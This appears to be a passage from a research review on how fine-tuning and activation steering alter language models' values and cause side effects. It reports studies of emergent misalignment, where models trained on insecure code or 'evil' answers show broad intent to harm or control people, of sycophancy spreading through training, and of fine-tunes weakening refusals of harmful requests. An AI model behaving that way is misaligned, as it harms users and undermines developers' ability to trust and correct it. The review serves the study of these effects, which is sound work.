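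They favour the explanation that a steered behaviour fades when the new data contradict it. The results for short replies fit this only partly. The data contained few examples that called for long replies, so by this explanation the replies should have stayed short. On average, most of the effect did remain: replies fell from 108 tokens to 61 after the edit and were 69 after SFT. But SOLAR's replies returned to their original length. The experiment also had no control to show how SFT changes the length of an unedited model's replies. A direct test would vary the share of contradicting examples and measure whether the behaviour fades more as that share rises.

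Refusal and brevity aren't values in the sense used here, so the experiment is mainly a warning about method. If an operator can still add a vector while the model runs, it is safer to recompute the vector from the new model after fine-tuning. If the edit is permanent, the operator needs to test the model's behaviour again after fine-tuning.

### Further training on top of a trained value

Compassion for animals is closer to a value. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned it from 3,000 synthetic texts. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples, with the same settings. On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after helpfulness training. After coding training it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the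 original score.

This fits the idea that new data do the most damage when they cover the same kind of conversation, but it doesn't show that the model lost compassion in particular. On 67 English questions about moral uncertainty in general, the score also fell after helpfulness training, from 58.0% to 46.4%, and rose to 71.9% after coding training. If helpfulness training made the answers shorter or less careful, both scores would fall. The experiment also didn't include the original Llama model for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 60.2% came from the 3,000 texts.

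Further training on code sometimes weakened the value too. Seawell and colleagues also used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On all 114 questions about animals, in many languages, the starting model scored about 44% (combining its separate scores on English and non-English questions). The score fell to 30.3% after GRPO on code and to 15.4% after GRPO on helpfulness.

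#### Why SFT overwrites a preference and DPO can preserve it

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested durability more systematically. They used SFT to produce eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy again on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers. After a second round of SFT, all eleven copies became neutral when the new data were roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data changed the copies little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral.

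The two training objectives help explain this. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a share $q$ of the examples favours A. SFT pulls $\pi(A)$ towards $q$, as it did with the simulated assembly's vote shares, whatever the model preferred before. DPO minimises $-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin given earlier for A over B and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. This is lowest when $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Writing out the margin gives

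$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With balanced data the last term is zero, so the model keeps its existing preference. The model becomes neutral only if the last term cancels that preference, so a stronger preference needs more lopsided data. Real training stops before it reaches this minimum, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

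GRPO has nothing to reinforce when a model gives the same answer every time it is sampled, because all the answers earn the same reward. From some starting points, no mixture of data made the model neutral when training included GRPO.

The history of a preference also affects how easily later training can remove it. Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the answers of the group they disfavoured, and counted how many of the models' answers switched to that group's. In models trained in three stages, 25% to 28% of answers switched if the model had favoured the same party from the first stage, compared with 62% to 83% if later stages had reversed its original preference. Yet when a prompt told these reversed models to choose the other side's answer, only 6% of their answers switched. A preference that resists prompting can therefore still be easy to remove with further training.

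This matters for small interventions, which usually try to change priorities a model acquired in much longer training. The resulting priorities may resemble the reversed preferences more than the original ones. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice opinions, and a priority expressed in advice could behave differently.

A preference can also pass to another model. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their partisan models answer ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models came to lean the same way as the partisan ones, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

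### Olmo 3's values after each training stage

These experiments add one or two stages of training to a small model. Commercial models go through more stages, and their developers seldom publish the versions in between. Olmo 3's developers do, so Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, could measure the values of its 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version after each stage. They used 43,960 requests, each of which puts two of 265 values in conflict. A judge model scored how far each reply favoured each value, and the researchers ranked the values by these scores.

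The ranking changed most during SFT on instructions and the DPO stage that followed. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, perhaps because it rewards only answers that a program can check, so the reward depends little on the model's priorities.

Sun and colleagues could partly predict the changes during DPO without training a model. For each preference pair, they took the difference between the activations on the preferred and the rejected reply and measured how far it pointed along each value's direction. These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. But most of the change in values reflected the model refusing less often. Many values in the test, such as respect for intellectual property, show mainly in refusals, so they all fall together when a model becomes more willing to comply.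 This can look like a change in dozens of separate priorities.

Similarly, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Half of the DPO pairs simply contrasted a reply from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the other half, which a GPT model had judged.

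Olmo is thus an exception to Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that preference training rarely changes a model's values. Preference pairs can undo part of what an earlier stage taught, even if nobody chose them for the values they express. A developer who adds a value before preference training would need to measure it again afterwards.

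## What fine-tuning for one value changes besides it

Measuring only the target value after training misses any side effects. When Nie and colleagues lowered security in Llama, for example, other ratings also moved, and many values shifted together when Olmo 3 began to refuse less often. A model can also become more flattering or make more factual errors. In each case, it is hard to tell whether the change comes from shifting the target value or would have followed from any fine-tuning on similar data.

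### Fifteen values from existing preference pairs

Arora and colleagues trained models on 15 of the traits they call AI values. Most are traits a developer might want, such as empathy, honesty and curiosity, but the researchers also included deception and violence to see how they affect safety.

The researchers combined four public collections of preference pairs and used a small Mistral model to list the values in every reply. The training set for honesty consists of the pairs in which exactly one reply expresses honesty. If the original raters had preferred the other reply, the researchers swapped the two, so training always rewards the one that expresses honesty. The largest training set has about 100 times as many pairs as the smallest. They then trained eight models, from base to fully instruction-tuned, using DPO with LoRA.

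They had to swap the replies in 52% of the pairs. This helps in studying side effects, because other qualities the raters rewarded, such as accuracy or a clear layout, should roughly cancel out, though features that correlate with the value itself will not.

As a test, the models wrote 6,360 texts on 212 political issues, in formats ranging from essays to raps, and the same Mistral model labelled the values each text expressed. The table shows the percentage of texts that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values. The prompt is an instruction to express that value.

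| Model | No intervention | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B, after SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
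| Mistral Nemo 12B, instruction-tuned | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

Training alone barely changed the five models that already followed instructions. The target value appeared in about 2.8% of their texts before training and 4.2% after it. The prompt had a much larger effect, and training on top of it added only 2.6 to 5.9 percentage points. This may be partly because the training carried over poorly to political essays and raps, which are unlike much of the training data.

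The prompt had no effect on base models until they were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may therefore have partly taught them to follow instructions in a chat, which would explain why combining it with the prompt works so much better on them than fine-tuning alone.

The amount of data explains little of the difference between values. With both training and prompting, justice appeared in 50% of texts and curiosity in 14%, although curiosity had more than four times as many training pairs. Political topics also give a writer more occasion to mention justice than curiosity. The DPO setting $\beta$ keeps a model close to its starting point, and for most values a smaller $\beta$ produced more of the target value. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised creativity from 22% to 51%. This is consistent with the DPO formula, but Bhatia and colleagues reported the opposite.

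### Related values in the same texts

Models trained for one value often expressed closely related values too. Those trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency.

However, Arora and colleagues list the five most frequent values for each target rather than the values that rose. In the models that had already been through SFT or full instruction tuning, respect is among the top five for 12 of the 15 targets, including violence, probably because it is common in whatever these models write about politics. Innovation is better evidence of a link, because it makes the list only when the target is creativity or curiosity.

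The same Mistral model selected the training pairs and judged the results. If it tends to label the same passage both creative and innovative, the link between those values may exist only in its labels. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models often make this kind of error with neighbouring values.

The undesirable values were hard to teach. In the models that had already been instruction-tuned, neither deception nor violence was among the five most frequent values after training for it. The most frequent values after training for deception were transparency and accountability.

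Arora and colleagues also counted how many different values each model expressed. The prompt reduced this number in all models, while training alone left it about the same or increased it. Telling a model to express one value therefore seems to make it express fewer others, which matters if the aim is to adjust one priority without changing the model's other values.

### Measuring 66 values after training for one

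Liu and colleagues measured how much each value changed, using scenarios in which two values conflict. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. Many are narrower than Schwartz's values. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work, not moralising unasked, and keeping quiet about personal political opinions.

They trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, for 49 of these values, one at a time. They did this once with DPO and once with SFT, for eight combinations of model and method. They then measured all 66 values in every trained model.

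Each DPO preference pair belongs to only one value's training set, so two values can't appear linked just because they share examples. Before DPO, the researchers trained the base models on 19,748 ordinary examples that they had screened for all 66 values. This taught the models to follow instructions without deliberately teaching them any of the values. In contrast, the SFT runs started directly from the base models, so some of the changes they produced may come from learning to answer as an assistant.

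Liu and colleagues describe a side effect with a score they call $G$. Let $a$ be the average score for a value before training, from 0 (the model never acts on it) to 1 (it always does), and let $a'$ be the score afterwards. Then

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A gain counts as a share of the room left above the old score, and a loss as a share of the old score. Suppose someone trains a model to give honest feedback on creative work and then measures four other values, with these invented results:

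| Value measured | Before | After | Change | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out flaws when everyone else agrees | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Respecting the user's chosen approach | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| Offering support in distress | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

The first formula alone would give the last value a $G$ of −1, because it would divide the loss of 0.10 by the 0.10 of room above the old score. Liu and colleagues added the second formula to prevent this. The lowest $G$ for Qwen3 8B after DPO was −6.20 with the first formula alone and −0.79 with both. $G$ can also be misleading, since admitting uncertainty gets twice the $G$ of pointing out flaws in the example even though its score changed half as much.

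All eight combinations strengthened the target values, with an average $G$ between 0.26 and 0.42. For Qwen3 8B after DPO, the average $G$ was 0.33 for the target and 0.18 for the other values, ignoring the sign. In plain score points, the target rose by 0.17 and the other values moved by 0.10.

Each run measured 65 values besides the target, and the typical one moved more than half as far as the target did. Chance probably explains only a small part of this movement, because each score is based on about 340 scenarios. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the training as generally targeted, because the side effects are smaller than the intended effect.

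In this kind of test, some values must score lower when another scores higher, because each scenario measures only the relative strength of two values. A lower score may mean only that other values now outrank that one. The test also can't easily detect whether a model has become better or worse at respecting all its values together.

Side effects were fairly similar across the eight combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. This is more encouraging than the results of survey training, where lowering one value could have opposite effects in two models. A value that rises in every run, whatever the target, could explain some of this similarity, but not all of it, because training for one value tends to affect a second about as much as training for the second affects the first.

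### Why activations predict the spread and descriptions don't

Similar activations predicted the spread between two values far better than similar descriptions did, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.05.

Liu and colleagues made the activation-based prediction before training for any of the values. For each value, the model wrote replies that support it and replies that oppose it, and the researchers computed a vector from these replies as in contrastive activation addition. The prediction for a pair of values is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The description-based method uses a separate model to turn the values' one-sentence definitions into vectors, then compares those.

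The definitions of values are a poor guide to how training on one will affect another. For example, one of the 66 values is to ask necessary clarifying questions before starting a task, and another is to avoid asking unnecessary ones. Their definitions share much of their wording, but a model trained to ask more questions will probably do worse on the second. Conversely, honest feedback on a poem and disagreement with a crowd are different subjects, but both require the model to contradict people.

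Another method supports this explanation. It applied the description-based method's text model to the example replies instead of the definitions. It predicted the side effects much better than the description-based method did, though not as well as the method that used activations. So a good part of the improvement comes from using examples of behaviour instead of descriptions of values.

One reason to expect activations to help is that DPO pushes the model along whatever distinguishes the preferred reply from the rejected one. If these differences point in similar directions for two values, training for one also pushes the model towards the other. Sun and colleagues' predictions for Olmo were more accurate. The tests differ, but they used the actual preference pairs, which would plausibly predict more than generic examples do.

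A correlation of 0.45 is too weak to rule out a side effect on any particular value, but a developer could use it to decide which of several dozen values to test first.

Liu and colleagues used the same vectors to sort 266 values from Huang and colleagues' study of Claude into four groups: personal relationships and emotional growth, rigour in reasoning and work, the welfare of society and third parties, and professional norms and intellectual honesty. These groups matched the observed spread better than two earlier schemes did, including one based on theories of human values. That scheme was at a disadvantage, though, because those theories don't cover assistant habits such as avoiding padding.

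#### Six values at once

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the trained values into a conversation, followed by the user request "tell me more". A robust model would return to its trained values instead of continuing to violate them.

Models trained on sets of values with more similar activation vectors were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions had no significant relation to robustness (0.12). Compatible values may reinforce each other, or six similar values may amount to one value with six times as much data. Liu and colleagues adjusted for how well each model followed its values without the inserted reply, which only partly rules out the second explanation. Training a model on one value with all 12,000 pairs would help separate the two.

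### Refusals

Arora and colleagues gave their models 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and a judge model decided whether each reply made a reasonable attempt to comply. Averaged over the eight models, refusals rose with training and prompts for empathy, honesty, legality and privacy. Refusals decreased with training and prompts for deception and violence, as one would expect, but they decreased even more for creativity.

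A likely reason is that refusals are correlated with certain values in the training data. Two of the four collections were made to teach harmlessness, and many of their pairs contrast a refusal with a reply that complies. Refusals often mention the law, so they will tend to count as expressing legality. They are seldom creative, so training for creativity may often reward the reply that complies. Swapping the replies doesn't remove this correlation, because the correlation is with the value itself. Retraining without the pairs that contain a refusal would test this explanation.

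If it is right, these changes are little evidence of how a creative or an honest assistant has to behave. They would still be side effects for anyone who builds training sets this way.

More refusals also aren't always an improvement. All 500 requests are harmful, so the test can't detect whether a model has started to refuse harmless ones too. Arora and colleagues conclude that inducing positive values increases safety, but to support that, they would also need to test the models on harmless requests.

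### Validation and human-like language

Arora and colleagues measured human-like language with AnthroBench, which covers 14 behaviours such as claiming emotions, a personal history or a body. In one kind of probe, a user describes a situation and how it feels, and asks whether the model can relate. A judge model then checks whether the reply claims a similar experience.

Fine-tuning for each of the 15 values increased expressions of empathy and validation of the user. In Mistral Nemo, fine-tuning for open-mindedness raised the expression of empathy and emotions more than any other value did, and fine-tuning for humour led the model to claim a physical form. Expressions of desire started high and were the only behaviour that fell in every case.

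The result matters because someone who trains a model for justice or privacy wouldn't think to check whether it has become more flattering. Arora and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic AI made people more extreme, more overconfident and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

But the experiment doesn't show that the training caused the change. The refusal results, and the detailed results on human-like language for Mistral Nemo, compare models that had both the training and the value prompt with models that had neither. In instruction-tuned models, the prompt produced most of the increase in the target value, so it may also have produced most of the side effects. A model told to express open-mindedness might well become more validating without any training. Testing the prompt alone would show how much of the change it causes.

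The experiment also lacks a model trained on random pairs from the same collections. An effect that appears with all 15 values, from violence to privacy, could easily come from something they share, such as the training procedure or an instruction to display a value.

### Test scores and the cost of warmth

Arora and colleagues report that training for a value had little effect on test scores. On MMLU, no model's average changed by more than 0.01. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, the largest change was a gain of 0.05 in the instruction-tuned Llama. If these scores are fractions of questions answered correctly, as is usual, that gain is five percentage points, which isn't negligible. TruthfulQA scores varied more: the average fell by 5.6 in the base Llama and rose by 4.2 in the instruction-tuned version.

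Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. According to Arora and colleagues, they fine-tuned several open models and GPT-4 on replies that GPT-4 had rewritten to be warmer and more empathetic. The trained models became more sycophantic and made more errors on TruthfulQA and on tests of general and medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues add that such training can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice.

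Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Their preference pairs come from collections meant to improve instruction-following and question answering, whereas the rewritten replies were not meant to improve either. They also warn that rewriting with GPT-4 can pass on other GPT-4 traits along with the warmth.

A simpler explanation is that their own training changed the instruction-tuned models too little to do damage. If training alone raises the share of texts with the target value only from 2.8% to 4.2%, one wouldn't expect it to reduce accuracy much. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A fair comparison would train models on each kind of data until they were equally warm, then count their errors.

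Research on Schwartz values raises a similar concern about safety. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used SFT to give models values such as benevolence and achievement, and studied how this affected the safety of the models' outputs. Their title refers to harms, whereas Arora and colleagues found that most desirable values increased refusals. But the studies differ in both method (SFT versus DPO) and values (Schwartz values versus traits such as honesty), so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

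### Emergent misalignment

The most dramatic side effect comes from training that isn't about values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. This broad misbehaviour after training on narrow data is called emergent misalignment. In one training example, a program copies a file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it. In one test question, a user says they have had enough of their husband and asks what to do.

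One explanation is that a model that learns to give bad answers in one subject also gives them in others. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that the model instead learns a character, a lasting disposition that affects its replies on any subject. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version used answers from a model told to be evil, and the comparison version used answers that were simply incorrect.

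A judge model then scored replies to other questions for clear intent to harm or control people, or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on incorrect advice scored near zero, while those trained on the evil answers scored much higher. Training on incorrect advice also lowered MMLU scores, but training on evil answers left them almost unchanged, so a model can misbehave broadly without losing knowledge.

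The comparison is somewhat biased towards the character explanation, because the evil answers already contain the malice that the judge is meant to detect. The insecure code result is surprising because nothing in the code expresses ill will towards people. A narrow definition of misalignment also excludes the merely wrong or dangerous answers one would expect from a model trained on bad advice. Still, the experiment shows that a disposition can spread from one subject to others with little effect on knowledge test scores. Su and colleagues also trained models to be sycophantic or to invent facts, and these traits appeared more strongly across subjects than evil did. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that sycophancy spread almost completely.

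The MMLU result also limits what we can conclude from Arora and colleagues' test scores. A model can become malicious without its MMLU score falling, so stable scores are not evidence that its values are stable.

#### The same training can have opposite effects

Emergent misalignment also depends on the exact model one starts with. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used versions of Olmo 3 saved at different points of pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to continue text. They fine-tuned each version on the same insecure code and measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers to general questions. Over the course of pre-training, the effect switched several times between making the model more misaligned and making it slightly safer.

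Accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable, so ordinary tests wouldn't have shown which was which. Wen and colleagues suggest that such generalisation relies on internal representations that can suddenly break down and recover, but they don't trace this in the model. They also measured misalignment from the probabilities of ready-made answers, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be in conversation.

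They also took two versions, one that had done well on their tests of generalisation and one that had done badly, and gave both the same instruction training with 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples. When harmful requests came with the beginning of a compliant answer already written, one version resisted in 53% of cases and the other in 21%. A developer who measures a value's side effects on one version of a model therefore can't assume they will be the same on the next.

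If narrow bad behaviour can spread, good behaviour might too. Liu and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2026), which reports that training models on specific positive traits with reinforcement learning improved their behaviour across a variety of evaluations. Such spread would help a developer who wants to strengthen care, for example, with little data, but it would be unwelcome to one who wants to change only one priority.

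### Safety changes in 213 public models

To judge a side effect of value training, we need to know how much fine-tuning changes a model anyway. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give a rough answer in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, 121 of Qwen3 14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B, that other people had published for purposes ranging from answering medical questions to writing tweets. They gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They measured the side effect as the difference between a version's average score in a category and the original model's.

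In many categories, the fine-tuned versions were riskier on average than the originals. Qwen's increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But both families became safer on average when asked to infringe copyright. In many categories, the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average change, so the average is a poor guide to any one version.

Many versions hardly changed. Yoshida and colleagues call a change of less than 0.08 points "largely unchanged". In their tests, the most common label applied to 44% to 65% of the combinations of version and category, and judging by the figures, that label was "largely unchanged". Fine-tuning therefore often weakens safety a little, sometimes weakens it a lot, and quite often does neither.

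The collection isn't a representative sample of what people do with these models. Several of the versions come from safety research, including one trained on insecure code, and 17 of the 121 Qwen versions are snapshots from only three training runs. The averages could be different for ordinary business uses.

These results show why studies of value training need a control. If a model trained for achievement becomes more willing to help with fraud, the cause may be unrelated to achievement. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Yoshida and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions is enough to weaken a model's refusals. The best control is a second copy of the model, trained on the same amount of data in the same format, but with nothing that favours the value. Nie and colleagues' control model, trained on its own unaltered survey ratings, comes close.

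Safety tests also take considerable resources to repeat for every trained value. As a possible alternative, Yoshida and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models what had changed, but the models named the right direction (safer, riskier or unchanged) in only 13% to 32% of cases, no better than guessing. Some of the failures may be due to format, since an answer had to contain one of five set phrases.

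They then trained an extra LoRA-like component to report such changes, using the test results as training data. On versions and categories that were both absent from its training data, it got the direction right in 56% of cases for Qwen and 52% for Gemma, compared with 48% and 51% for always answering "unchanged".

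## What activation steering for one value changes besides it

Steering has side effects too, because a steering vector affects everything the later layers compute, including computations unrelated to the target value. In the VIAS experiment, for example, steering towards one value changed compliance with the other values more than it changed compliance with the target.

### Do compatible values rise together?

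If steering towards one value strengthened its neighbours on the Schwartz circle and weakened the opposite values, a developer could predict many side effects from the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether this happens, using the seven steering methods compared earlier. They looked first at the vectors and then at the steered models' answers.

For each method, they computed a vector for each of the 20 values and subtracted the average of all 20 to remove what the vectors have in common. They then measured the cosine similarity of each of the 190 pairs of vectors. The table shows the rank correlation between these similarities and $T$, the score for how compatible two values should be. The correlation would be 1 if more compatible values always had more similar vectors.

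| Method | Source of the vector | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | Differences between activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Differences between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | Differences between activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Differences between activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
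| BiPO | Effect on the output | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | Effect on the output | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Effect on the output | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| No steering (average activations) | | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Vectors made from differences between activations partly reproduce the circle, unlike vectors optimised for their effect on the output. On the base Qwen model, both kinds produced the target value about equally well, so testing for the target value alone wouldn't have revealed this difference.

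Even the best correlation leaves many pairs of values out of place. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that people's questionnaire answers also form the circle only approximately, so there is no reason to expect a perfect match. Their p-values (below 10⁻¹³ for the best method) exaggerate the certainty, because they treat the 190 pairs as independent when all of them come from the same 20 vectors. The division between the two groups of methods is more convincing, because it persisted when the researchers used new examples and when they paraphrased every question and answer.

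The labels on the examples may explain some of the match. Most of the examples come from a collection of arguments that can each have several value labels. Neighbouring values probably share arguments more often than opposed ones do, which would make their vectors similar regardless of how the model represents those values. When the researchers preferred arguments with a single label, the correlation for contrastive activation addition on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The unsteered activations also matched the circle less well on this sample, so the labels may not fully explain the drop. But about half of the arguments in the sample still had several labels, and a stricter test could lower the correlation further.

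Instruction tuning weakens the match to the circle for every method and roughly halves it for contrastive activation addition. This limits the practical use of the result, since most people talk to instruction-tuned models. Within a family, larger models match the circle better. With contrastive activation addition, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Gemma 3. The much stronger Gemma 4 31B reaches only 0.38, so general ability isn't enough. Small differences between models mean little, because the paper gives both 0.50 and 0.37, in separate comparisons, for what appears to be the same method on the same Llama model.

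#### Effects on the other values' questions

To see whether the vectors' arrangement matters for behaviour, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the two base models towards each value and tested them on the questions for the other 19. Some vectors raise nearly every value, and some values are easy to raise, so they subtracted both effects from the results. They then averaged what remained for pairs of values at each distance on the circle, from one step to ten.

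If steering follows the circle, these averages should fall steadily with distance. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly steady fall, the difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama. The output-optimised methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where they tended to help distant values more than near ones.

Subtracting the average change makes it hard to tell whether opposed values fall. Suppose steering towards care raises the score for concern for all people by 12 points and the score for power by 4, and the average rise is 8. After subtraction, concern scores +4 and power −4, although steering made the model favour both more often. The results therefore show that compatible values gain more than opposed ones, but not that strengthening care will weaken power.

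The side effects of weaker steering could also look less orderly because noise hides the pattern. On Llama, three of the four difference-based methods moved the target value two to three times as much as the output-optimised methods did. The fourth, ODESteer, is evidence against this explanation, since it moved the target as little as the output-optimised methods did and its side effects still followed the circle to some extent. Across all methods and both models, orderly side effects correlated more strongly with how well a vector set matched the circle than with how much it moved the target, by 0.18 on one measure but only 0.06 on the other.

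The methods differ in the same way on the foundations in moral foundations theory. Difference-based vectors were more similar within a family of foundations than across families, by 0.04 to 0.10. For output-optimised vectors, this gap was between −0.03 and 0.03.

### Causal graphs of values

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way link, where strengthening one value changes another but not the reverse. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for such links in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (They are a different team from the Kang and colleagues who trained LLaMA on Europeans' value profiles.) They draw a graph in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second.

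The researchers gave questionnaires on 17 values to two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. The models answered in 100 invented roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and once without a role. In each case they also strengthened one of 25 sparse-autoencoder features, the recognisable components of an activation described earlier. This produced 2,525 value profiles. A standard algorithm then searched them for pairs of values that remain related after accounting for the others, and worked out the direction of the arrows where it could.

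The test used 25 new roles and different questions, and measured which other values changed whenever a role or a feature changed one value. The table shows how often values changed when the graph marked them as affected (expected) and when it did not (unexpected). For comparison, GPT-4o drew a second graph based on Schwartz's theory.

| Model and method | Learned graph: expected | Learned graph: unexpected | Schwartz-based graph: expected | Schwartz-based graph: unexpected |
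|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma 2B, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graph does better than the one drawn from theory, but its expected and unexpected rates are only 6 to 13 points apart in three of the four rows, and the gap is large only for feature steering on Llama. In every row, about half of the values that the graph marked as unaffected changed anyway, so a developer who checked only the predicted side effects would miss many of the actual changes.

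These rates are high partly because Kang and colleagues count any difference in a value's score, in either direction, as a change. A different answer to a single question can be enough. The graph also doesn't predict whether a value will rise or fall, which is usually what a developer most needs to know.

The arrows may not be causal either. An outgoing role could make a model both more sociable and more optimistic without either trait affecting the other, and the algorithm can wrongly draw an arrow between them. The poor results of the Schwartz-based graph are also weak evidence against the circle. The 17 values include social cynicism and avoidance of uncertainty, which Schwartz's theory doesn't cover, so GPT-4o had to place them without guidance from the theory.

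The experiment suggests that steering can be more selective than prompting. By the researchers' count, a role prompt steered an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while a single feature steered 4.3 in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

The most thorough measurements of side effects cover behaviours rather than values. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) list 67 assistant behaviours, including empathy, asking for clarification, giving examples, admitting uncertainty and refusing borderline requests. They steered three instruction-tuned models towards one behaviour at a time and measured all the others.

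The researchers made the vectors by contrastive activation addition, with about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. They counted a behaviour as steerable only if its vector changed it in the right direction, which left 47 to 52 behaviours per model. They tested the vectors on 96 prompts, from requests to fix code to messages from angry customers, because a behaviour can appear only in situations that give it an opportunity. For each vector, they checked how strongly they could apply it in each direction before the text deteriorated. The model then wrote four replies to each prompt at each of five strengths, from negative to positive.

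A judge model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores at different strengths. The side effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour is the average slope of these lines over all prompts, multiplied by the width of the range of strengths.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
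| Steered behaviours | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth of them | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most of these changes were small, but a few were large. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points. All these changes are measured from the strongest negative to the strongest positive strength, so steering in one direction from zero would have roughly half the effect. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects don't come from disturbing the activations in general.

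#### Elaboration against terseness

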